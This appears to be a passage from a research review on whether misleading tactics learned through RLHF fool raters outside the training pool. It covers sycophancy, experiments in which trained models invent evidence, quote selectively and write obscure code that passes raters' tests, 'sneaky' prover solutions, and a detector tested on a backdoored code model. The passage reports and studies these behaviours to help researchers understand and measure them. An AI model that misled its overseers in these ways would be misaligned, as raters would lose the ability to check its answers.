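| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 52% | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak in all three datasets, and much of it was legitimate. For example, raters in all three favoured agreement when the user had made a correct factual claim. A reward model could still learn from such cases to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

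The pools differ most in the last column. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote on replies to their own prompts, clearly favoured agreement when they were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement. The conjecture predicts this difference, because many of Community Alignment's raters shared prompts and so were often judging replies to something they had not written.

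Anthropic's crowdworkers fit less well with the idea that sycophancy works on the person being agreed with. They also rated replies in their own conversations, but their preference for agreement in these cases was only 3.4 points. One possible reason is that they were paid to talk to the model and may not have cared much about the views they expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as playing the role of a user. An Arena visitor is more likely to be asking about a real quarrel.

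The datasets differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Their users asked about different things, and different models wrote the replies. In Community Alignment, 70% of pairs were equally agreeable, so fewer pairs could reveal a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the task, since voting for a favourite model may require a different kind of judgment from comparing replies that express different values. They did not train any models on these data, so it is unknown how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

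The most prominent case of sycophancy in a released product may also involve users' own reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it had made the model sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed such problems to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. If those signals came from users reacting to replies to their own messages, the case fits the conjecture but does not test it. A test would require training a second model on third parties' ratings of the same conversations.

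### How much sycophancy comes from human ratings

The argument so far depends on the assumption that models learn sycophancy from ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this by measuring sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. The first stage produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that to produce answers that win comparisons with other answers.

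The researchers gave each version multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They defined a model's lead as the log of the ratio of its own answer's probability to a wrong answer's, and the push as how much a user's claim reduced that lead. The model switches to the wrong answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a push of 2 overturns an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 5.

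Base models were already influenced by a claim placed before the question, and some sources influenced them more than others. A professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who was said to be nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of claims in base models and their finished versions, and in 196 of 200 cases the same claim had the stronger effect in both. Later training mostly increased the lead of a model's original answer over the alternatives, by a factor of about two to twenty. The finished models therefore tended to switch answers less often, although the claims did not necessarily push them less.

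When a user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, however, the base models mostly kept their answer, while the later versions gave it up more often at every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of even those they were most certain of.

The models' tendency to give way was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest at that stage, and training on comparisons reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. Training on comparisons can therefore increase or reduce the tendency, but isn't needed to create it. Human approval might still contribute indirectly, because whoever chose the example answers for fine-tuning may have favoured polite and accommodating ones.

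These findings are consistent with those of Sharma and colleagues, who found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. However, Yao and colleagues looked only at single-letter answers to factual questions, mainly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Praising a bad poem or taking a user's side in a quarrel could have a different origin.

If a model was already sycophantic before it was trained on ratings, that sycophancy was not fitted to a pool of raters. Its appeal to many different people would therefore not be evidence that averaging over raters produces tactics that work broadly. To attribute sycophancy to ratings, researchers have to compare the model just before training on ratings with the model afterward.

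Training can also increase sycophancy without any human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a language-model judge that followed written criteria. Another model wrote the criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and for their opposites. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, policies trained to show these values gave inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for policies trained on the opposites. The rate was higher for the value than for its opposite in all 20 pairs.

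The researchers picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it shows that a policy can learn to agree with users because of how a developer words the criteria for a model judge, even if no person has rewarded the agreement.

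## Whether wrong answers made convincing by training mislead people outside the training pool

A sycophantic reply works best on the person it agrees with, but a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could fool anyone who can't easily check it. Raters who accept such an argument can't report the problem, because they believe the answer is right.

The main evidence comes from the experiment behind the example about open-access journals, which Wen and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Critics have since found serious faults in how the team trained its models, but they did not repeat the tests on people, which are the part of the experiment that bears on who gets fooled.

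### Two tasks and three training rewards

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens. They cut the options for each question from four to two, keeping the right answer and the wrong one that had tempted the most people. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

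The team first fine-tuned two small open models on examples, using Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. It then trained them with PPO, with two alternative rewards for reading and one for programming.

One reward model for the reading task was trained to predict judgments that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for a different purpose in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They hired 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform, and kept 21. These raters read language models' arguments about QuALITY questions and decided which answer was right. They had no time limit but could not see the passage. The other reward model for the reading task was trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons on all kinds of topics.

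No large set of human judgments existed for programming, so Wen and colleagues observed their own raters in a pilot. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

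The team recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests.

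The team originally hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who performed badly or carelessly in a training phase, particularly readers who agreed with any argument the model produced. The final panels were therefore probably harder to fool than a random sample of the original hires.

### Approval rose but accuracy did not

The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table gives the results, with changes in percentage points.

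| Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: Pareto raters | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three conditions. After training on the Pareto raters' judgments, readers of the model's arguments were wrong 58.5% of the time even though they could see the passage, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

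The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the change. With the trained model, readers more often accepted a wrong answer with complete confidence. Programmers more often accepted a wrong program with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

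Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and showed people 160 of the questions. These models did become more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good explanations, and many readers said they were unsure. This suggests that the large increases in false positives came from what the models learned from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

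### How the trained models misled people

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but what it invented before RLHF was often irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model also quoted real passages selectively. In one case, both versions wrongly said that the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were aliens, not robots. The reader noticed that the starting model's quotation did not support this, but the trained model's quotations persuaded the reader that it "provides the evidence needed".

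The trained model also argued more consistently. Before training, it sometimes defended answer A at length and then switched to B, which made the mistake easy to notice. After training, it stuck to one answer, and its reasoning errors were harder to see.

On the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them hard to follow and relied on tests. In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The starting model's program was clearly structured, and the rater could see that it missed a case. The rater could not follow the trained model's program and accepted it after it passed the three tests the rater had written.

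The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

These programming tactics work against people who check programs in a particular way. A person who ran all 34 tests would have rejected the program immediately, and someone who habitually tried large or awkward inputs might have too. The effect could therefore be limited to certain pools of raters, even if the tactics fool nearly every programmer who writes a few simple tests.

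It is unclear whether more time would have kept the raters from being misled on the reading task. QuALITY's answer key comes from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, but those readers were not shown an argument for the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' ability or time limit, which they list as a limitation.

### How many raters the answers misled, and from which pools

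Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few. Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models' answers. It rose for 71% of raters when the reward came from the Pareto judgments, for 76% when it came from Chatbot Arena, and for 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in all three conditions, though only narrowly in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters.

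These percentages make it unlikely that the tactics exploited only the quirks of individual raters, and the higher approval shows that the tactics did more than exploit errors in the reward model. The percentages do not measure how many people are susceptible, because an individual's error rate over a limited number of answers can rise or fall by chance. Some of the 29% whose rate did not rise may be as easy to mislead as the rest.

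In both reading conditions, the people misled were Upwork readers, while the rewards came from a different pool, either Pareto's raters or Chatbot Arena's visitors. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expected those visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. The visitors vote unpaid for the answer they prefer, whereas the Upwork readers were paid to decide which answer about a long passage was true.

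Despite these differences, training on the Chatbot Arena votes raised the Upwork readers' false positive rate by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 24.1 points from training on the Pareto judgments, which concerned the same kind of question the readers were judging. If tactics depended heavily on the pool and task that produced the reward, the votes on general questions would probably have had a weaker effect. This is the experiment's best evidence for the smoothing hypothesis.

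In the programming condition, the team modelled the reward on how the study's own raters checked programs. The result therefore shows that training can produce programs that defeat a known method of checking, but not that people who check programs in other ways would accept them.

None of the conditions included the comparison that would give a transfer ratio. Wen and colleagues did not show the answers to new visitors from Chatbot Arena or new raters from Pareto, so the effect on the training pools is unknown. It is possible to set a rough lower limit, though. Suppose new Arena visitors would also have accepted 46.7% of the starting model's wrong answers. Training could then have raised their rate by at most 53.3 points, which puts the transfer ratio at no less than

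$$\frac{23.5}{53.3} \approx 44\%$$

Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions, so the 23.5 points have a margin of error of roughly 13 points, and the limit could be closer to 20%. The limit would also change if Arena visitors started from a different rate. The calculation rules out the tactics having almost no effect outside the training pool, but they could have lost a substantial part of their effect there, or none of it.

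### What the pools had in common

All three groups involved in the reading task had difficulty checking the answers. Pareto's raters had no passage, Chatbot Arena's visitors often spend only a minute or so on a vote, and the Upwork readers had a long passage but little time. People who can check the answers might not be misled in the same way.

A small test by Chiang and colleagues gives some idea of how careful checking changes verdicts. They had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge 160 comparisons for each of two pairs of models. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they checked the facts with search engines, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90%.

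Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters' mistakes, including factual errors that voters overlooked. The students also chose the stronger model more often, preferring GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 87–89% of comparisons, compared with 81% for the voters. A reward model trained on the votes could therefore learn to favour some answers that careful readers reject. However, the test used answers from ordinary models and did not select for persuasive errors, so the gap could be larger for the kind of answer that Wen and colleagues studied.

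Whether people see an opposing argument also matters. Wen and colleagues' raters read an argument for only one answer. In some of Khan and colleagues' tests, a single model also argued for one answer, and people judged poorly when that answer was wrong. They were significantly more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers.

Khan and colleagues optimised the arguments with best-of-n sampling, using a preference model to pick the most persuasive one. This widened the difference, at least when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. As lone advisers became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because the arguments for wrong answers improved most, but in debates, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate. The same people might therefore accept an argument when they read it alone and reject it when they read it next to a good reply. Comparing different groups of people would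 not reveal this.

### A critique of how the models were trained

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found problems in Wen and colleagues' code while trying to build on their work. Carroll had also worked on the experiment with gullible simulated users described earlier. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and as an ICLR 2026 blog post. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about how often standard RLHF leads models to do so.

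Chandna and colleagues' main finding is that the models were usually given too little information in the reading task. During reinforcement learning, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged that in about 86–88% of cases the shortened version did not contain enough to settle the question. Neither reward model received the passage at all. Since the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the main thing the policy could learn was how to sound convincing.

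When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. Their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. With two options per question, a model that always picks one letter will be right about half the time, and the original models' accuracy was around 50%.

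Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Llama-2 can't process such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and gave the reward model instructions closer to those in Khan and colleagues' study. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. With enough information, the policy had a better way to earn reward than inventing evidence.

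In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new instructions but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone cannot explain the original decline. The original model or instructions must also have contributed, but they did not test these separately. Their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

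The code for the programming experiment had similar but milder faults. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be another reason the programs became hard to read. The critics did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

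They also reran only one of the two reading conditions, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days, and they did not show any answers to people. Their improved model still answered about 28% of questions wrongly, and it is unknown whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. The rise in accuracy does not rule this out, because a model can become more accurate and still argue more persuasively when it is wrong.

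### The original team's reply

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, which was meant to imitate imperfect supervision, since people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. The team had not told the models to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. It also argued that many common rewards can be exploited, and that using one should not count as deliberately producing bad behaviour. It said of the shortened passages that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that companies with limited computing power may face the same problem.

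The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. A reward model that cannot see the passage resembles a rater who has no time to read it. But cutting the policy's own copy only prevents the policy from answering correctly, and doesn't represent any human weakness. The comparison with Khan and colleagues' raters is also imperfect. Those raters had no passage either, but a tool marked which quotations came from it, so an invented quotation would have stood out. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a model defending a wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right.

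The result is better evidence about what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones than about ordinary training. A reader would reasonably have taken it as evidence about ordinary training, because the original paper describes its methods as a standard RLHF pipeline and, according to the critique, does not mention the shortened or missing passages.

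### What the human results still show

The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, but much less doubt on whether the answers in this experiment misled people. That is because raters from outside the training pools accepted many more of the trained model's errors, whatever caused those errors, even though they had the full passages.

But the training faults may have affected how broadly the tactics worked. A reward model given only the question, the options and the argument can reward only what sounds convincing without the passage. Confident quotations and precise figures probably appeal to many kinds of reader. Training with a reward model that is given the full passage might lead a policy to exploit narrower weaknesses, such as hurried raters' tendency to skip the middle of a long text. If so, the experiment could overstate how well tactics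 from ordinary RLHF carry over to new pools. This is conjecture, since nobody in the work discussed here has trained a policy with the full passage and then tested its wrong answers on people.

The result is still relevant to products, because many questions have answers that neither the raters nor the reward model can check. A reward model that scores a summary of a long contract without access to the contract would be in much the same position as the one in the experiment.

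If persuasive errors fool people from several pools, a developer needs a check that does not rely on people's impressions. Wen and colleagues tried one that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a secret cue, but it did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with ordinary-looking RLHF. Methods that detect deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that a model learned without anyone intending it.

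### Answers trained to fool a small model

Another experiment started with a language model as the judge and brought in people later. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned from known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions when it played a "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

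Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones usually had a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that did not match the words of the problem. Contractors who judged the solutions under a time limit were fairly accurate, but their accuracy fell from round to round. The verifier's training used no human ratings, so the tactics could not have been fitted to a particular pool of raters. Errors that were hard for a small language model to find were also hard for people.

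This is limited support for the view that some persuasive errors mislead people broadly. Kirchner and colleagues describe the test on sneaky solutions as a pilot with design flaws, and the contractors were again short of time. The training also directly rewarded wrong answers, which ordinary RLHF does not do, so the experiment cannot show how often such errors would arise by accident.

When the same researchers trained the large model only to reach the right final answer, with no judge to persuade, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution took longer to judge them and made more mistakes, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. Raters can therefore make more errors after training even if the model has not learned a tactic for persuading them, because nothing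 in the reward encourages clear writing. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on true correctness raised the false positive rate only a little, so this explanation probably accounts for only part of the effect there.

Stronger judges were much harder to mislead. Verifiers trained with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. With about a hundredth, no attack succeeded after the initial round within the training time allowed. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in debates: GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately than weaker models did, with both strong and weak debaters. Human experts may also be harder to mislead than other raters, but the judges in both cases were language models.

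## How a study could tell broad from pool-specific effects

Calculating a transfer ratio requires testing one trained model's answers on both new raters from the training pool and raters from a different pool. None of the experiments described so far did this. A study that did could use ordinary training methods, but it would need many more people.

### Two pools and two policies

Suppose researchers have two pools of raters, A and B, judge the same pairs of answers. They train one reward model on A's choices and another on B's, using the same number of comparisons for each. They then train two copies of the same starting model, one against each reward model. Any differences between the resulting policies, A and B, come from either the raters' choices or chance.

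The study should use questions with known answers, such as reading comprehension and programming problems, so that the researchers can tell whether raters were misled or just have different tastes. On open-ended questions, taste could explain much of any difference between the pools. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they read, while hallucinations and other errors played a part in only 14%. The new study should also ask raters whether they like each answer, because someone who likes an answer but marks it as wrong has not been misled.

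Policies A and B need the same amount of optimisation, which identical settings do not guarantee. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that runs with the same penalty for drifting from the starting model sometimes ended up at quite different distances from it. For some experiments, the team therefore adjusted the penalty during training to reach a chosen distance, which would also work for A and B. The policies and reward models also need the full text of every passage. Otherwise, the policies may learn little except how to sound convincing, as Chandna and colleagues' critique suggests.

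Four groups then judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them: the raters who supplied the training data, new raters from the same pool, new raters from the other pool, and experts with no time limit. The raters from the other pool should also be new because people who have spent days comparing similar answers may have become better at spotting errors.

### What each kind of tactic predicts

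Let F be the false positive rate, with a subscript for the pool that judges the answers. The transfer ratio for policy A is

$$T_A = \frac{F_B(\pi_A) - F_B(\pi_0)}{F_A(\pi_A) - F_A(\pi_0)}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and π_A is policy A. Suppose new raters in both pools accept 45% of the starting model's wrong answers. If those from A accept 65% of policy A's wrong answers and those from B accept 55%, the ratio is 10/20 = 50%. Policy B has a ratio of its own, with the pools exchanged.

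The table gives rough predictions of how many percentage points the false positive rate would rise for a policy whose tactics all work at one level. The numbers are invented.

| Level | Original raters from A | New raters from A | New raters from B | Untimed experts | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Individual level | large for a few people | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | undefined |
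| Pool level | 20 | 18 | 4 | about 0 | 22% |
| General level | 20 | 19 | 18 | between 0 and 18 | 95% |

The ratio is meaningful only if training clearly raises the false positive rate among new raters from A. In the first two rows, both numbers in the ratio would be near zero, so it could take almost any value.

A real policy will probably use tactics from several levels, which puts its ratio between the extremes, as in the earlier illustration (0.44/0.88 = 50%).

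The range for experts is wide because a tactic could mislead every pool of hurried raters and still fail with people who have time to check. In that case, a developer could expose the tactic by carefully checking a small sample of answers.

### Analysing the verdicts

Some raters accept more answers than others, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the verdicts are not independent of one another. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each rater and each question a term of its own. If p is the probability that rater i accepts a wrong answer to question j, a suitable model is

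$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \tau T + \omega O + \delta\,TO + a_i + b_i T + q_j$$

Here T is 1 for answers from policy A and 0 for answers from the starting model, and O is 1 for raters from the other pool and 0 for raters from pool A. The term a_i is the rater's general leniency, b_i is how much more or less than average the training sways that rater, and q_j is how tempting the question's wrong answer is. The coefficient τ is the effect of training on new raters from pool A, ω is the difference between the pools before training, and δ is how much the effect of training changes in the other pool. We should expect δ to be close to zero if the tactics work broadly and clearly negative if they are specific to pool A. In the example above, τ is 0.82 and δ is −0.42.

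*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a model of this type, with terms for the participant and the item, to compare how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers.

The coefficient δ and the transfer ratio can disagree when one pool is harder to mislead from the start. Suppose B's raters accept only 10% of the starting model's wrong answers. A shift in log-odds that raises the acceptance rate from 45% to 65% among A's raters would raise it from 10% to 20% among B's. The rise is half as large in percentage points, so the transfer ratio is 50%, but δ is zero. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by using a pilot to find questions on which the two pools start from similar rates. They should also decide in advance which measure to base their conclusion on.

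### How many raters the study needs

Suppose training raises false positives from 45% to 65% in one pool but only to 55% in the other. The study has to detect that one rise is 10 points larger than the other. This involves four cells, since each of the two pools judges the starting model and the trained one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of judgements in each cell is

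$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2475 + 0.2275 + 0.2475 + 0.2475)}{0.10^2} \approx 760$$

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The four numbers in brackets are the variances p(1 − p) for acceptance rates of 45%, 65%, 45% and 55%.

This assumes that every judgement is independent. If each rater judges m answers and any two of a rater's judgements have correlation ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each cell then needs about 2,200 judgements, or 110 raters, and the four cells together need 440 raters.

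Having each rater judge both models greatly reduces this number, because a lenient rater is lenient towards both and her leniency cancels out of the difference. If she judges 20 answers from each model, the factor becomes

$$(1 - \rho) + m\rho(1 - c)$$

where m is now the number of judgements per model and c is the correlation between her leniency towards one model and her leniency towards the other. If c is 1, the factor is 0.9 and about 35 raters per pool are enough, instead of 220. If c is 0.5, because some people are more susceptible than others to what the training added, the factor is 1.9 and the study needs about 72 raters per pool. No rater should see two answers to the same question, since the second would help her judge the first.

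Even a study of this size would measure the ratio only roughly. If the true ratio were 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way, so the study could rule out 0% and 100% but could not distinguish 40% from 60%.

More raters cannot make up for too few questions or too few training runs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, both models answered about 100 of 250 questions wrong. At that rate, getting 200 usable questions would require starting with at least 500, and more if three models all have to be wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports one set of human evaluations without error bars, explaining in the caption that the largest source of variance was randomness across training runs, which the team could not estimate. A difference between a single policy A and a single policy B could therefore be due to chance in training. The researchers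 should train several policies per pool and add a term for the training run to the analysis.

The study's cost would be moderate by the standards of the field. The crowdworkers for *AlpacaFarm* earned a median of $21 an hour. At that rate, 144 raters who each spent three minutes on 60 answers, 20 from each of the three models, would earn about $9,000 in total. Collecting 10,000 training comparisons from each pool at the same speed would add about $21,000. Training small models is relatively cheap, since most methods in *AlpacaFarm* took less than two hours on one machine with eight processors. Larger models cost far more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes a full training run for each of nine reward models, with human judges for the results, and calls the process "exceedingly expensive".

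### Varying the number and diversity of raters

The crossed experiment gives the transfer ratio for one pair of pools. A second experiment could test whether averaging over raters makes tactics broad. The researchers would keep the number of labels fixed, say at 8,000, and vary how many people supplied them and how many pools those people came from. New raters, some from the training pools and some from a pool that supplied no labels, would then judge the resulting policies.

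The table applies the earlier illustration (S = G = 0.09, I = 1, and training that picks the best of 1,000 tactics) to four versions of this experiment.

| Who supplied the labels | Effect on new raters from the training pools | Effect on an unused pool | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters from one pool | 1.10 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 40 raters from one pool | 1.29 | 0.64 | 50% |
| 200 raters from one pool | 1.36 | 0.68 | 50% |
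| 10 raters from each of four pools | 0.98 | 0.79 | 80% |

The smoothing hypothesis predicts that tactics transfer better to outsiders as the raters become more diverse. If the members of a pool share few traits that outsiders lack, the transfer ratio should be close to 100% in every row, and the effect on outsiders should grow with the number of raters. If they share many such traits, the ratio should rise only when pools are added, as in the table. If the ratio stayed low however many pools took part, that would be evidence against the idea that averaging filters out narrow tactics.

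If the total number of labels is fixed, ten raters would each have to label 800 pairs while two hundred would each label only 40, so the smaller group would be more practised and perhaps more tired. One remedy is to have everyone label a few hundred pairs and then use only some of each person's labels.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Gooding and Mansoor kept the number of comparisons fixed, but they varied how much raters agreed rather than how many there were, and scored the resulting summaries by word overlap with reference texts. *PrefMoE* (2026), a study of simulated robots, retrained reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people and kept all other settings the same. It measured how well the robots moved, so it does not show whether new raters would have liked their behaviour.

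### Ruling out other explanations

A low transfer ratio might only mean that B's raters are more skilled or have more time. Suppose they are half as easy to mislead as A's raters, whoever supplied the training data, and that every tactic is fully general. Policy A then raises false positives by 20 points in pool A and 10 in pool B, for a ratio of 50%. Policy B also raises them by 20 points in A and 10 in B, but its ratio is 20/10 = 200%, because B is now the training pool. The geometric mean of the two gives the right answer:

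$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$$

The same calculation cancels any difference in overall strength between the policies, such as one caused by B's labels being noisier. If each policy instead worked half as well on the other pool, both ratios and their mean would be 50%. This is the main reason to train a policy on each pool.

Random assignment would give a clearer answer about working conditions. The researchers could recruit one group of people and randomly give half of them three minutes per answer and the other half fifteen. The two halves would then be separate pools that differed only in their time limit. A ratio well below 100% would show that the time limit itself shaped the tactics. Comparing two contractors' staff could not show this, because the two groups differ in many ways. The same approach would work for pay or instructions.

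Reward-model error shrinks both rises and makes the transfer ratio less precise, but it does not bias the ratio. To limit this, the researchers could save several versions of each policy during training and run a pilot to pick the one that most misleads its own pool. They would then need fresh raters for the main test, because the version they picked would tend to have done well partly by luck. Training two policies on separate halves of pool A's raters would show how much policies vary when the pool stays the same.

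A policy may also infer who is judging, and the clue can be as small as a demographic detail in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compared a reward model's scores for identical answers to prompts that differed only in such a detail, and found systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The reward model also preferred content tailored to the prompt, so training against it rewards a policy for tailoring.

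In the crossed experiment, both pools should therefore judge answers to the same prompts, which should contain no personal details and be written by people other than the raters. Differences in prompts are a bigger problem in the diversity experiment, because one policy learns from several pools. If the programming questions went to one pool and the history questions to another, the policy could learn separate tactics for each pool. It would then mislead new raters from all the training pools without having learned a general tactic. Assigning the questions to pools at random prevents this.

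In a study of sycophancy, by contrast, new raters from both pools would have to write their own messages and judge the replies.

### The closest studies so far

Several studies have trained a reward model on one group and tested it on another, which takes much less work because it requires no policy and no new verdicts. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Because these contractors all came from a single pool, a test across pools would have to find a drop larger than 2.8 points before anyone could attribute it to the pools.

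*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM's ratings to adapt reward models to each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Australia. It tested each adapted model on held-back ratings from other people in the same country. Ordinary training on a country's data raised an older reward model's average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%, but raised that of a newer model from the Tülu 3 family only from 62.6% to 62.9%.

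If national tastes differed greatly, the newer model should have gained more. Even the older model's gain may have little to do with nationality, because the extra training also taught it about the kinds of prompts and answers in PRISM. Testing the Chilean reward model on Australians would separate these two effects, but the main results cover only tests within a country. Some countries also had little more than 20 participants, and the researchers held back only about 15% of them for testing, so a few people could determine the result.

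*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) comes closer to testing a model on raters outside its training pool. It trained a language model to predict how offensive people would find a text, leaving out groups such as raters from Brazil and those aged 50 or over, and then tested the model on those groups. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on one area of preference data and tested them on others. Another dataset usually has different prompts, answers and instructions as well as different raters, so a drop in accuracy would not show that the raters were responsible.

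Reward model accuracy is also a poor measure of learned tactics. If a tactic decides only 2% of the comparisons in a test set, two pools could disagree about it completely and the reward model's accuracy would differ between them by at most two percentage points. A policy trained against that reward model could still use the tactic in most of its answers.

Ali and colleagues trained separate language models on ratings from opposing groups: women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. All participants rated answers from the same set, and the two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. The researchers repeated the experiment with seven starting models. On average, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035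 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

These differences are small but consistent, and they show that the choice of raters affects the trained model. They do not show whom the models please or mislead, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. If liberals and conservatives had both judged both models, the study would have been a crossed experiment on taste. Some of the difference may also come from how the groups used the rating scale, since conservatives rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did.

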